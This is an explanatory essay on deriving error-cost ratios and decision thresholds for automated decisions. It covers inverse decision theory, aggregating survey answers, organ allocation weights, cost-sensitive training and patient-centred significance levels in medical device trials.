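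The threshold is also the most anyone can learn from yes/no decisions, as Lieli and Stinchcombe point out. Clear-cut cases barely help to find it. A caseworker who pays every claim with a 1% chance of fraud and suspends every claim with a 99% chance could have a threshold anywhere between those figures, so a wrongful suspension could be anywhere from 99 times as bad as a missed fraud to 1/99 as bad. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case were completely certain, no method could find the threshold, however many decisions it had.

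They also calculate how many decisions are needed to estimate the caseworker's true threshold, c, to within ε, the largest error the researcher will tolerate. The estimate has to fall between the most suspicious claim the caseworker paid and the least suspicious one they suspended. It is therefore within ε of c if the record includes at least one claim with a probability less than ε below c and at least one less than ε above it.

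Let p_c be the density of claims around the threshold, so that a claim has a chance of at least p_c × ε of falling in the narrow band on either side. The chance that m claims all miss one of the bands is at most exp(−m × p_c × ε). To keep the total risk of failure for the two bands below δ, the researcher needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

If probabilities of fraud were spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c would be 1. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and an error of at most 0.05, 74 decisions would be enough. With a true threshold of 0.9, the estimate could then be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, and the cost ratio from 5.7 to 19. Limiting the error to 0.01 would narrow the ratio to between 8 and 10 but require 369 decisions. If claims near the threshold were a tenth as common, that would rise to about 3,700. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than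 a constant factor.

A survey can reach similar precision with about 20 questions, because the questions can be chosen to be close calls. Observing people can still be worthwhile because they may judge real cases differently from described ones. Laidlaw and Russell mention this gap between description and experience as a weakness of methods that ask people to compare error rates.

### Imperfect decision-makers

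This calculation assumes that the caseworker uses all the evidence correctly. Laidlaw and Russell show that it still works for a caseworker who ignores some of the evidence, provided the researcher knows which part. Suppose that 60% of claimants with a suspicious travel record have moved abroad, but that payroll data would split these claimants into one group in which 10% have moved and another in which 90% have. A caseworker who never looks at payroll data suspends all their claims, including some that the full file would show are 90% likely to be honest. The caseworker is acting on the 60% probability from the travel record alone, so 60% is the figure to use in estimating c. The same formula gives the number of decisions required.

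If the researcher doesn't know what the caseworker ignores, they may still be able to recover the threshold under further technical conditions, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε², so halving the margin of error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. Knowing only that the caseworker's decisions are nearly optimal isn't enough to recover the threshold, even with unlimited data. The results also don't cover people who misjudge probabilities as prospect theory describes, a case Laidlaw and Russell leave for later work.

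Often the caseworker knows more than the researcher, for instance from having spoken to the claimant. Lieli and Stinchcombe derive limits on the threshold for this case. Take a group of claims of which a share p is fraudulent, and let Q be the share that caseworkers suspend. Every suspended claim had a probability of at least c, so c × Q can't be more than p. Every paid claim had a probability below c, so p can't be more than Q + (1 − Q) × c. Together these give

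(p − Q) / (1 − Q) ≤ c ≤ p / Q.

If 30% of the claimants in one group are fraudulent and caseworkers suspend 40% of that group, c is at most 0.75. If 60% of another group are fraudulent and caseworkers suspend only 20% of it, c is at least 0.5. The caseworkers therefore consider a wrongful suspension between one and three times as bad as a missed fraud, whatever they learned from the claimants.

The same limits show how badly the method can mislead. HMRC suspended every Child Benefit claimant whose travel records prompted an enquiry, so Q is 1, and 39% of claimants in closed cases were ineligible. HMRC's threshold was therefore apparently no higher than 0.39, which would make a wrongful suspension less than two thirds as bad as a missed ineligible claim. But 54% of matches in the pilot had proved ineligible. If officials expected the same rate again, their decision is consistent with thinking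 a wrongful suspension slightly worse than a missed ineligible claim. The National Audit Office also found no proper consideration of how much risk to accept, so inverse decision theory may infer a threshold that officials never had.

### Whose costs the decisions reflect

Even a well-measured threshold reflects how the decision-maker weighs errors. In Laidlaw and Russell's examples, the decision-makers are an emergency room doctor and a government imposing a quarantine, while the patient and the traveller are only the people being decided about. Likewise, a claimant whose payment stops has made no choice from which to infer a cost.

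Officials' decisions also reflect costs that only officials bear. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve whom Capistrán Carmona quotes, recalled that a central bank draws much more political criticism for acting early against inflation than for acting early against unemployment. A caseworker who expects a reprimand for every missed fraud and hears nothing about wrongful suspensions will have a low threshold for suspending claimants, however much they sympathise with them. A system trained to copy that threshold would preserve the effect of the reprimands even if they stopped.

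Past decisions are more useful for finding the error costs implied by an agency's present practice. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group to see, for example, whether a doctor requires stronger evidence before treating uninsured patients. A welfare agency could check whether its caseworkers suspend single parents at a 50% probability of fraud and couples at 70%. It could also show claimants the overall ratio of error costs its past decisions imply and ask whether they accept it. But discriminatory decisions are evidence of a fault, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that systems that learn from human decisions could reproduce racism and sexism.

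### Choices that affected people do make

Claimants do have some choices before or after an error, most obviously whether to appeal. Someone who spends ten hours on an appeal that they think has an even chance of success must consider the suspension at least as bad as losing 20 hours. This gives a lower limit for that person, but the absence of an appeal gives no upper limit, because a claimant may not know that they can appeal, may be too ill to do it or may expect to lose. HMRC's long questionnaires would have discouraged people with good cases. An agency that took a low appeal rate as a sign of little harm could lower the measured cost of its errors by making the form longer. Appeals also provide no information about the cost of missed fraud, so they can't supply a ratio by themselves.

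Opting out is more informative when the alternative is clear. Dong and colleagues asked people to imagine trading faster decisions against wrongful rejections. An agency could offer a real choice between an automated decision in two weeks and a caseworker's decision in eight, and publish the error rates of both. If people switched to caseworkers once the automated system's wrongful rejection rate was more than 3 percentage points higher, that would suggest they consider six more weeks of waiting about as bad as an additional 3-percentage-point risk of wrongful rejection. But many people keep the default option, and some would avoid the automated system at any error rate because they dislike it. People with savings can also wait more easily, so a household that chooses the faster system may be short of money rather than indifferent to mistakes.

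Responses to alarms are the most suitable observed decisions for setting error costs in a loss function, because the same person bears the consequences of both kinds of error. Suppose the agency sends claimants an optional warning that their predicted income looks wrong, together with the probability that it is. Checking takes an evening, and ignoring a correct warning leads to a debt. If a claimant checks at 20% but not at 10%, their threshold lies between the two, which implies that they consider an unnoticed error between four and nine times as bad as a needless check. By sending different claimants warnings at different probabilities, the agency could observe decisions near these thresholds, which ordinary records lack.

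People's decisions also depend on how much they believe the warnings. Those who have had many false alarms stop responding, which doesn't mean they no longer mind being in debt. They may see "20%" and assume the real chance is 2%. The agency could ask them how likely they think the warning is to be right, and use that figure instead of its own. The ratio also applies only to an evening's checking, not to a two-month suspension.

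The agency therefore still has to ask people about the suspension itself. It can at least test its survey by also giving it to caseworkers, whose decisions are on record, and comparing the threshold each caseworker states with the one their past decisions imply. If the two differ widely even for people who make such decisions every day, the agency would be unwise to expect the survey to work better on claimants, who have never made one.

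## Combining the answers and putting the loss function to use

Even a good survey produces a separate cost ratio for each respondent, but a system can apply only one threshold to a claim. Somebody has to combine the answers, and the usual ways of averaging them give different results.

In the cancer trial, Ali and colleagues estimated the weight each of ten people gave to a false alarm, which is also that person's ideal threshold. Three people had a weight of 0.125, three had 0.141, two had 0.031, and the others had 0.328 and 0.359. Here are four ways to combine them:

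| Rule | How many times worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the weights | 5.5 | 0.155 |
| Median of the weights | 6.5 | 0.133 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios (the tenth root of their product) | 7.0 | 0.125 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 10.6 | 0.087 |

The arithmetic mean of the ratios is the least trustworthy. The two people with a weight of 0.031 each have a ratio of about 31, and together these make up 59% of the total. Each of those two ratios could be anywhere from 20 to 63, so the mean could be anywhere from about 8 to 17. With the same imprecision, the result from the mean weight stays between 5.3 and 5.6.

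The arithmetic mean also depends on which error is the numerator of the ratio. If the researcher instead records how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed cancer, the ten answers average 0.20, which makes a missed cancer 4.9 times as bad as a false alarm rather than 10.6 times. The geometric mean gives 7.0 either way.

### Comparing one person's harm with another's

A respondent's choices reveal only the ratio between the two harms, so a ratio of 31 could reflect either an unusual dread of missed cancers or little concern about false alarms. Adding up harm across people requires a common unit, and each way of averaging assumes a different one. Averaging the ratios treats a false alarm as equally bad for everyone, so the person with a ratio of 31 counts as suffering enormously from a missed cancer. Averaging the inverted ratios treats a missed cancer as equally bad for everyone, so the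 same person counts as barely minding a false alarm. Averaging the weights assumes that the two harms add up to the same total for each person.

The geometric mean gives the same result whatever unit is used for each person, and the median uses only the order of the answers. Either rule can therefore be applied without judging whose harm is greater, but for the same reason neither can account for differences in how much people are harmed.

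In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. He assumed that each person and society as a whole follow expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and different weights for the ten participants could justify any threshold from 0.031 to 0.359.

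Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem only describe how people choose between gambles, so their sum need not measure anybody's welfare. Peter Diamond (1967) rejected the assumption that society should follow expected utility theory. If an agency can investigate only one of two equally suspicious claimants, a sum of utilities treats tossing a coin and always picking the same person as equally good, but most people would think the coin fairer. A loss function has the same limitation, since it normally treats ten wrongful suspensions of one household as no worse than one suspension each for ten households. John Rawls (1971) objected more broadly that adding up harms ignores the distinction between persons and lets small gains to many people outweigh a disaster for one.

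An agency that shares Rawls's worry can give extra weight to the people an error would hurt most. It should publish that weight separately, because the weight is the agency's own judgement and not something respondents reported.

### Exaggerated answers

People who know how the agency will combine their answers may exaggerate. If the agency takes the arithmetic mean of the ratios, one participant whose true ratio is 31 could claim 1,000. That would raise the mean from 10.6 to 107 and lower the threshold from 0.087 to less than 0.01.

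Averaging the weights limits the effect of exaggeration, because each weight must be between zero and one, but people can still gain by exaggerating. If the two people most bothered by false alarms both claimed a weight of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.155 to 0.286, much closer to the 0.328 and 0.359 they really want.

The same two lies would not change the median, because both people are already above it and would only move further up. If they claimed a low weight instead, they could only move the threshold away from what they want. In *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), Hervé Moulin assumed that each person has one preferred point on a line and likes other points less the further away they lie on either side. Nobody can then gain by lying to a rule that picks the median. He also showed that the organiser can add fixed votes, chosen in advance, without giving anyone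 a reason to lie. An agency that wanted to be cautious about suspensions could add a few votes for a threshold of 0.9.

Metric elicitation relies on much the same assumption, which holds for respondents with a constant cost ratio. (With an even number of respondents, the agency should decide beforehand to use the lower or the upper of the two middle answers. Averaging the two gives the people in the middle a small reason to exaggerate.)

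The median does not protect against a campaign that changes who takes part. A large minority can also have no effect on it. Suppose 51 taxpayers want a threshold of 0.5 and 49 claimants want 0.9. The median is 0.5, the same as if no claimants had answered. If two more claimants replaced two of the taxpayers, the median would rise to 0.9.

### Weighting groups

Giving each claimant's answer more weight and taking a single weighted median of all the answers is safer than averaging the two groups' medians. Moulin's result still applies to the weighted median as long as the agency fixes the weights before the survey. Averaging the medians, which here gives 0.7, brings back the reason to exaggerate. Claimants who want 0.9 would do better to answer 1, because that would raise the final threshold to 0.75.

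The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, faced unequal group sizes in a survey about kidneys. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 65% of the 431 respondents were transplant hospital professionals and only 10% were patients. The overall averages therefore mostly reflect the professionals' views, so the report also shows the results with six groups weighted equally. But equal weighting gave the general public and others, a group of about four people (1% of respondents), as much influence as the 280 hospital professionals.

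Giving a group's answers more weight makes sense when the group is a smaller share of the sample than of the people affected, or when it bears more of the harm. But weighting can't make up for having surveyed almost nobody in the group.

Sometimes the agency should report more than one loss function. It can run the system with the claimants' threshold and with the taxpayers', then count the claims on which the results differ. If there are few, almost any compromise is acceptable. If there are many, an average such as 0.7 may be a threshold that hardly anyone in either group supports. The choice is then political, and whoever makes it should see both results.

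### What became of the lung weights

The OPTN had run a similar exercise for lungs in 2020. It wanted to rank patients by a single score, so it asked patients, professionals and the public to compare pairs of priorities. As with setting error costs, the task was to turn many people's answers into numbers for an algorithm, though these numbers were not error costs. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, report that 196 people took part. They mostly favoured children, patients who are biologically hard to match, and survival both on the waiting list and after a transplant. Efficient placement ranked low, except among people from the organisations that recover organs from donors. An analysis of the existing rules for lungs from adult donors found very different priorities, with distance making up 81% of the implied score and medical priority 10%.

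The OPTN's lung committee repeated the survey exercise itself rather than simply adopting the community's averages. Its members had already reviewed the community's results, according to a meeting summary from the OPTN (2020), so their answers were not an independent check. The committee then had ten sets of weights simulated in two rounds. It settled on 25% for survival on the waiting list, 25% for survival after a transplant, 15% for biological disadvantages, 25% for access for children and past living donors, and 10% for efficiency.

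In the simulation, these weights reduced deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260. Giving waiting-list survival twice the weight of survival after a transplant would have reduced them further, to 231, with almost the same share of recipients dying within two years of a transplant (23.7% against 23.4%). Respondents had favoured equal weights, but they answered before the simulations existed. They might have chosen differently if they had seen the simulated death counts, although the committee also cared about survival over five years, which these figures don't cover.

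Faster simulations make it easier to show people such consequences. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes an algorithm that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. The researchers simulated 50,000 policies and built a website where committee members could explore the results. Patients could use a similar website to choose between outcomes, as in metric elicitation, instead of judging importance in the abstract.

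The lung policy took effect in 2023, but its weights have since changed. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found that more organs were going to patients out of the official order, according to its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The OPTN's board responded by raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cutting the other weights in proportion. It put the change into effect as an emergency measure, and the public was still submitting comments in July 2026.

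The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, objected that the board had acted without involving patients and against the unanimous opposition of the lung committee. It also pointed to modelling in which the change increased deaths on the waiting list, particularly among patients who are hard to match. The simulations from 2021 give a rough idea of the trade-off. Raising efficiency from 10% to 15% increased deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269, and reduced the median distance between donor and recipient from 353 to 283 nautical miles. (In those simulations the extra weight came only from the two survival goals, so the actual change may have a different effect.)

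The board may have had good reasons, since a ranking is of little use if hospitals and organ recovery organisations don't follow it. But the board gave more weight to the priority that most survey respondents had ranked low. A welfare agency that surveys claimants should decide in advance who may change the cost ratio later, and whether claimants will have a say.

### Moving the threshold

The simplest way for the agency to use its ratio is to leave the trained model alone and change the threshold. This works only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities (that is, if the model is well calibrated). Yang and Bi (2025), in *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, give QRISK-3 as an example of poor calibration because it has overestimated the risk of heart disease among patients in England. They also describe an imaginary cancer classifier that gives one group of patients an average risk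 of 95%, although only 85% of them have cancer.

Suppose a fraud model had the same fault and respondents' answers put the threshold at 0.9. The agency would suspend claims that scored 95%, when it should pay them because their true probability of fraud is 85%. It would in effect treat a wrongful suspension as less than six times as bad as a missed fraud, although respondents had judged it nine times as bad.

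To fix this, the agency needs a set of claims that it didn't use for training and whose outcomes it knows. It can group them by score, compare each group's average score with the actual rate of fraud, and adjust the scores to match. A common method, Platt scaling, replaces each score p with

σ(A × ln(p / (1 − p)) + B),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and the designer chooses A and B to bring the scores as close as possible to the actual rates.

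Yang and Bi propose weighting underestimates of risk more heavily than overestimates when measuring calibration error. In their cancer example, the average error is 0.0675 if both directions count equally and 0.1275 if underestimates count five times as much. This weighting could suit a tool that shows patients a risk score and leaves the decision to them. An agency that already bases its decision threshold on error costs should calibrate without those costs, because also shifting the probabilities towards the less harmful error would count the same asymmetry twice.

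### Building the costs into training

The agency can instead use the costs during training, by giving each honest claim in the data a weight of c_FP and each fraudulent claim a weight of c_FN. If a claim's true probability of fraud is p, the output that minimises the usual training loss (cross-entropy) is then

f = c_FN × p / (c_FN × p + c_FP × (1 − p)).

This output is at least 0.5 exactly when p is at least c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), the usual threshold. If c_FP is nine times c_FN, a claim that is 90% likely to be fraudulent gets an output of 0.5, and one that is 80% likely gets 0.31. The system can therefore suspend every claim with an output of at least 0.5 and make the same decisions as before.

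With a flexible model and plenty of data, the two methods should give nearly the same result. Moving the threshold is then more convenient, because the agency can update the ratio without retraining and the outputs are still probabilities. But a small model can't be accurate everywhere, and weighting makes it focus on the cases with the highest error costs. *Analyzing Cost-Sensitive Surrogate Losses via H-calibration* (2025) shows that training with costs can do strictly better for small models under common assumptions about the data. Training with costs also did consistently better on a standard collection of datasets.

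Weights can also differ from case to case. In pretrial detention, for example, the harm of wrongly releasing someone depends on the crime they go on to commit, and the harm of wrongly jailing someone depends on how long they are held. Economists have taken such costs from a cost-benefit analysis and used them to train models on records from Broward County, Florida. Weighting a logistic regression this way reduced the total cost of its decisions by about 12%, but it also increased the number of people the model would wrongly have kept in jail from 105 to 143, out of roughly 2,300 defendants.

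The comparison was with a model that ignored costs, so it doesn't show that weighting works better than moving the threshold. But the results show that the outcome depends heavily on where the costs come from. Defendants might have given different costs, and the same method could then have jailed fewer innocent people instead of more.

### Training before the costs are settled

If the agency has to set a threshold today, it can handle uncertainty about the costs by putting the average cost of a wrongful suspension and the average cost of a missed fraud into the usual formula. The averages are enough because the expected harm of suspending a claim depends only on the first, and the expected harm of paying it only on the second.

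Uncertainty matters more when the agency has to train the model before it knows the ratio, perhaps because the survey is still running. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, propose treating the costs as random and training the model to minimise the expected cost over all the values they might take. Komisarenko (2026), in *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, explains how this works. Let y be 1 for a fraudulent claim and 0 for an honest one, and let p be the model's current estimate. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training adjusts the estimate, is

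(p − y) × w(p).

Here w(p) is the probability density of the threshold at p, multiplied by the average total of the two costs when the threshold is p. If the threshold will almost certainly be close to 0.9, a claim with an estimate of 0.5 has hardly any influence, since a small change in its estimate wouldn't change the decision.

The standard training losses are special cases. Squared error corresponds to treating every threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For cross-entropy, w(p) is 1 / (p × (1 − p)), which puts the most weight on thresholds close to 0 and 1. A designer who uses either loss is in effect making an assumption about error costs.

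Komisarenko and Kull mostly describe the uncertainty with Beta distributions, a two-parameter family of distributions between 0 and 1. A survey could supply the parameters. A Beta distribution with the same mean and spread as the ten cancer weights has parameters of about 1.6 and 8.6. But that spread measures how much people disagree. If the agency uses the average answer, it needs its uncertainty about the average instead, which for ten people is only about a third as wide.

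In experiments on images, Komisarenko and Kull found that Beta losses reduced misclassification costs and improved accuracy compared with cross-entropy and other common losses. Matching the training loss to the expected costs mattered less than the theory might suggest. They compared 63 losses on 99 different assumptions about costs, and the loss that most often ranked in the top ten was based on a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 25. This distribution is centred on equal costs and puts nearly all the weight on thresholds between 0.36 and 0.64. But on a dataset of chest X-rays, with costs that put the threshold around 0.1, that loss did 3% worse than the best of the common losses. An agency with a lopsided cost ratio should therefore try several losses on its own data.

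### How precise the ratio has to be

Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 1. As shown earlier, a system with a threshold of t then wrongly suspends a share (1 − t)² / 2 of all claims and misses fraud in a share t² / 2. Let c be the true threshold, and scale the costs so that a wrongful suspension costs c and a missed fraud costs 1 − c. The expected loss per claim is

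L(t) = c × (1 − t)² / 2 + (1 − c) × t² / 2.

Multiplying this out gives (c − 2ct + t²) / 2, which is the same as

L(t) = [c(1 − c) + (t − c)²] / 2.

The loss is lowest when t equals c, and using any other threshold raises it by a proportion of

(t − c)² / (c(1 − c)).

If a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension, c is 0.1. If the ratio estimated from the survey is only four, the threshold is 0.2, which raises the expected loss by 0.01 / 0.09, or 11%. Treating the two errors as equally bad gives a threshold of 0.5 and raises the expected loss by 0.16 / 0.09, or 178%.

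The same formula shows how far off a survey can be before the expected loss rises by more than 5%:

| How many times worse a missed fraud really is | True threshold | Survey answers that add at most 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 to 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.9 to 5.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 5 to 29 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 30 or more |

The results are the same if a wrongful suspension is the worse error.

By the same formula, the choice between averages matters less than the disagreement between the participants. If the mean of the ten cancer weights is the right answer and a designer uses the arithmetic mean of the ratios instead, the expected loss rises by less than 4%, again with evenly spread probabilities. With the median threshold of 0.133, the expected loss, judged by each person's own weight, is 22% above the minimum for the person with a weight of 0.359 and 35% above it for the two people with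 a weight of 0.031. Measuring their views more precisely wouldn't help, because no single threshold suits them all.

Bontempi (2023) is more worried about errors in the costs. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* calculates how much the expected loss rises when a decision-maker misjudges either the probabilities or the costs. Errors in the costs often raised the loss as much as errors in the probabilities, and sometimes more. In some cases the loss reached about three times the minimum, but mostly when the outcome was nearly certain and the minimum was therefore small. With a probability of 5% and a cost of 0.5, for example, the minimum is only 0.025. Still, Bontempi's main point is reasonable: researchers put enormous effort into slightly better predictions and very little into finding out what the errors cost.

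Small errors in the ratio matter more when many cases have almost the same probability and that probability is close to the threshold. As an extreme example, suppose that all HMRC knew about the claimants it flagged using travel records was that about 39% of them were ineligible. If a wrongful suspension is really 0.7 times as bad as a missed ineligible claim, the threshold is 0.41, and HMRC should pay all the flagged claimants. If a survey gives 0.6 instead, the threshold drops to 0.375, and HMRC suspends them all.

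Under the true ratio, those suspensions produce a loss of 14,400 × 0.7 = 10,080, compared with 9,300 for paying all the claims. That is 8% more, whereas with evenly spread probabilities the same mistake would add only 0.6%. The 8% figure may understate the mistake's importance, because the mistake also determines whether 14,400 eligible claimants lose their payments. HMRC could make the decision less sensitive to the ratio by collecting more evidence first. For instance, the payroll check from its pilot would have separated many of the claimants who were still working in the UK from the rest, leaving fewer cases where the exact ratio mattered.

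## Medical device trials: error rates computed from patients' answers

Medical researchers have already carried out nearly the whole procedure, from survey to loss function to threshold, for trials of implanted devices. A regulator relying on a trial can approve a useless device, which exposes patients to the risks of an implant for no benefit, or reject a good one, which denies patients a treatment that would have helped. Unlike a fraud system's errors, both of these errors affect patients with the same disease.

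Regulators usually guard against the first error with a fixed significance level, often 2.5%, which is the chance that a useless device passes its trial. A lower level keeps out more useless devices but also more good ones, and the fixed level is the same however ill the patients are and whatever they would risk to get better. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, call the conventional figure "purely arbitrary". Bayesian decision analysis replaces it with the level that minimises patients' expected loss, given how bad they consider each error.

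### From the survey to the significance level

The values came from a discrete choice experiment in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied them to one such device. If it works, it gives patients an extra year of life, during which their physical activity is markedly limited. Whether or not it works, it raises the risk of dying within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the risk of complications by 10 points.

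Count the extra year as 100 points. The cost ratios that Chaudhuri and colleagues report for different versions of the device then imply that patients consider the added complications a loss of about 70 points and the added deaths a loss of about 8. A patient who gets a useless device suffers the harm without the benefit, and a patient who is denied a good one misses the benefit but also avoids the harm:

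L₁ (approving a useless device) = 70 + 8 = 78

L₂ (rejecting a good device) = 100 − 78 = 22.

A wrongful approval is therefore about three and a half times as bad as a wrongful rejection (3.52 before rounding).

The next ingredient is a prior probability, meaning how likely the device is to work before anyone has tested it. The researchers chose 50%, because experts are supposed to be genuinely uncertain about a treatment when they put it to a trial. If α is the significance level and β is the chance that the trial rejects a good device, the expected loss per patient is

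0.5 × α × L₁ + 0.5 × β × L₂.

How β depends on α is a matter of the trial's size. This one follows 600 patients with the device and 600 without it for 40 months, and compares how often they die or go into hospital with heart failure. The assumed yearly rates are 33.2% with a working device and 40.3% without one. The trial's result is a test statistic that varies around 0 if the device is useless, with a standard deviation of 1. If the device works, the statistic varies around

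δ = −½ × ln(33.2 / 40.3) × √845 ≈ 2.817,

where 845 is the expected number of patients who die or go into hospital. The regulator approves the device if the statistic is above some cut-off, λ. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best cut-off:

λ = δ / 2 + ln(L₁ / L₂) / δ ≈ 1.855.

A useless device gets past this cut-off 3.2% of the time and a good one 83.2% of the time. Those are the study's main results (the second figure is the trial's statistical power). Other levels do worse:

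| Significance level (α) | Chance of rejecting a good device (β) | Expected loss per patient, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 31.2% | 3.82 |
| 2.5% | 19.6% | 3.13 |
| 3.2% | 16.8% | 3.10 |
| 5% | 12.1% | 3.28 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 4.58 |

The rule is equivalent to the familiar decision threshold. L₁ / (L₁ + L₂) is 0.78, so the regulator should approve the device if it is at least 78% likely to work. A trial result exactly at the cut-off means the device is 78% likely to work. A 78% chance of gaining 100 points is just enough to make up for 78 points of harm.

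For the average patient, the conventional 2.5% level raises the expected loss by only about 1%, so the method improves very little on it. The method matters more for patients who are far from average. Chaudhuri and colleagues found a more risk-tolerant group whose best level was 9.4%, which implies that they consider a wrongful approval only about 0.8 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. For them, the 2.5% level raises the expected loss by more than half. A risk-averse group considered the device's harms greater than its benefits even if it worked, so for them the regulator should reject it without a trial.

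The 3.2% therefore suits neither group. But patients can refuse an approved device, so approval does little harm to risk-averse patients who know the risks, while rejection takes the choice away from everybody. The calculation leaves this out, since it compares losses per patient and assumes that a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection would affect about the same number of people.

### How firm the 3.2% is

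L₂ is a small difference between two large numbers, so small changes in the inputs can change the cost ratio a lot. If a working device added 0.9 years of life instead of a full year, the ratio would rise from 3.5 to 6.4 and the best level would drop to 2.0%. At 0.8 years the ratio would be 36 and the level 0.4%, and at 0.7 years the device wouldn't be worth having. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the baseline as relatively robust to the added risk of death. Raising that risk from zero to one percentage point lowers the best level only from 4.5% to 2.0%, but raising the added risk of complications from 5 points to 12.5 lowers it from 7.7% to 1.3%.

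Errors in the survey would have the same effect. The best level would have been about 2.2% if respondents had considered the complications 10% worse, and about 4.2% if they had considered them 10% milder. The problems with wording and description discussed earlier could easily shift an answer by that much.

The best error rate also depends on the prior chance that the device works, which patients didn't supply. It would be 1.6% if that chance were 30%, the conventional 2.5% at 43%, and 6.0% at 70%. The researchers were right not to ask patients for this number, because how often such devices work is a question of fact, not values. But this means the 3.2% reflects more than patients' preferences. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership of regulators and industry that coordinated the study, obscures this in *Heart Failure Patients’ Preferences for Treatment Risks and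 Benefits* by describing the patients as "willing to accept" an error rate of 3.2%. The survey asked them about deaths, complications and extra years, and the researchers calculated the error rate.

The best significance level also depends on the size of the trial. With 1,200 patients per arm instead of 600, the same values and the same prior would give a level of about 1%, because a larger trial can exclude more useless devices without rejecting many good ones. A regulator who applies 2.5% to both trials is acting as if a wrongful approval were 4.7 times as bad as a wrongful rejection in the smaller trial and 0.9 times as bad in the larger one. A designer could reuse the cost ratio elsewhere, but not the significance level, because it is an error rate and has the same weakness as Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people to one innocent.

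### Patients who have already had the treatment

The risk-tolerant heart patients were more likely than others to have had a cardiac device before. A similar gap appears among people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom have had electrodes surgically implanted in the brain (deep brain stimulation). Chaudhuri, Ben Chaouch and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Bayesian decision analysis to maximize value*, calculated the best significance levels for a trial of a new Parkinson's device. The conventional level is 5%. The best level was between 4.0% and 10.0% for patients who had already had the operation, and between 0.2% and 4.4% for those who had not. In both groups, patients with worse symptoms would accept more false approvals.

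The answers came from the threshold-technique survey by Hauber and colleagues, who also asked patients how long they would wait for a device. The average wait they would accept ranged from 4 to 13 years, depending on the benefit. Waiting matters because the number of patients in the trial was chosen along with the significance level in the Parkinson's analysis, and a larger trial makes both errors less likely but usually takes longer.

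The gap may exist because experience changes people's minds. People who have had brain surgery know what it was like and what the device did for them, while others may imagine something worse. Selection would also produce this gap, since people who dread brain surgery tend not to have it. Fullard (2024) cites earlier research in which women considering the operation were more likely than men to fear complications and to decline. People whose operation went badly may also be less likely to fill in an online questionnaire.

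The electrodes themselves might also alter attitudes to risk, but *Intermittent subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces risk-aversive behavior in human subjects* reports an effect in the wrong direction to explain the gap. Intermittent stimulation in an experiment may not act like a permanent implant, though.

Researchers would have to survey the same patients before and after surgery to learn whether experience or selection explains the gap, and the answer affects whose values a regulator should use. If it is experience, new patients overestimate the harm, and a strict trial would deny them devices they would later be glad to have. If it is selection, the experienced patients are unusually willing to take risks, and a level of 10% would expose more cautious people to too many useless implants. Both probably play a part. Neither group represents everyone with the disease, since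 95% of Hauber and colleagues' respondents were white and 70% had a four-year college degree.

### Who pays, and what regulators do with the results

Six device makers and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, paid for the heart failure study. Several of its authors worked for those companies, which had also helped develop the survey. Two others, Shomesh Chaudhuri and Andrew Lo, co-founded a firm that advises on healthcare investments. Manufacturers benefit from a less strict significance level, and modest changes to the prior or the assumed benefit can move the result above or below 2.5%.

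The method doesn't always favour industry, though. *Use of Bayesian decision analysis in the design of patient-centered clinical trials* (Ben Chaouch, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the safety of an imaginary dialysis device, using answers from 599 people with kidney failure. The best significance level was 1.2% for the risk of bleeding and below 0.1% for the risk of serious infection, both stricter than the usual 2.5%. Independent surveys would still be more convincing. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E22 guideline*, about a draft international guideline on patient preference studies, includes a complaint that the draft has no way to credit patient groups' own studies, which may be less biased than company-funded ones.

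Few companies have used the method so far. Rincon-Gonzalez, Selig and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design*, describe its uptake as "limited" and blame this partly on a shortage of good data on patients' preferences. Several of them had themselves worked on the heart failure or Parkinson's studies.

The FDA encourages such surveys but doesn't promise to follow them. Its current guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, replaced the 2016 version in March 2026. It covers devices from early design to enforcement after they are on sale, but it binds neither the FDA nor companies. The agency also states in *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* that including patients' preferences doesn't change its review standards. A company can therefore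 argue that patients' values support a level of 3.2%, but it can't require the FDA to use that level.

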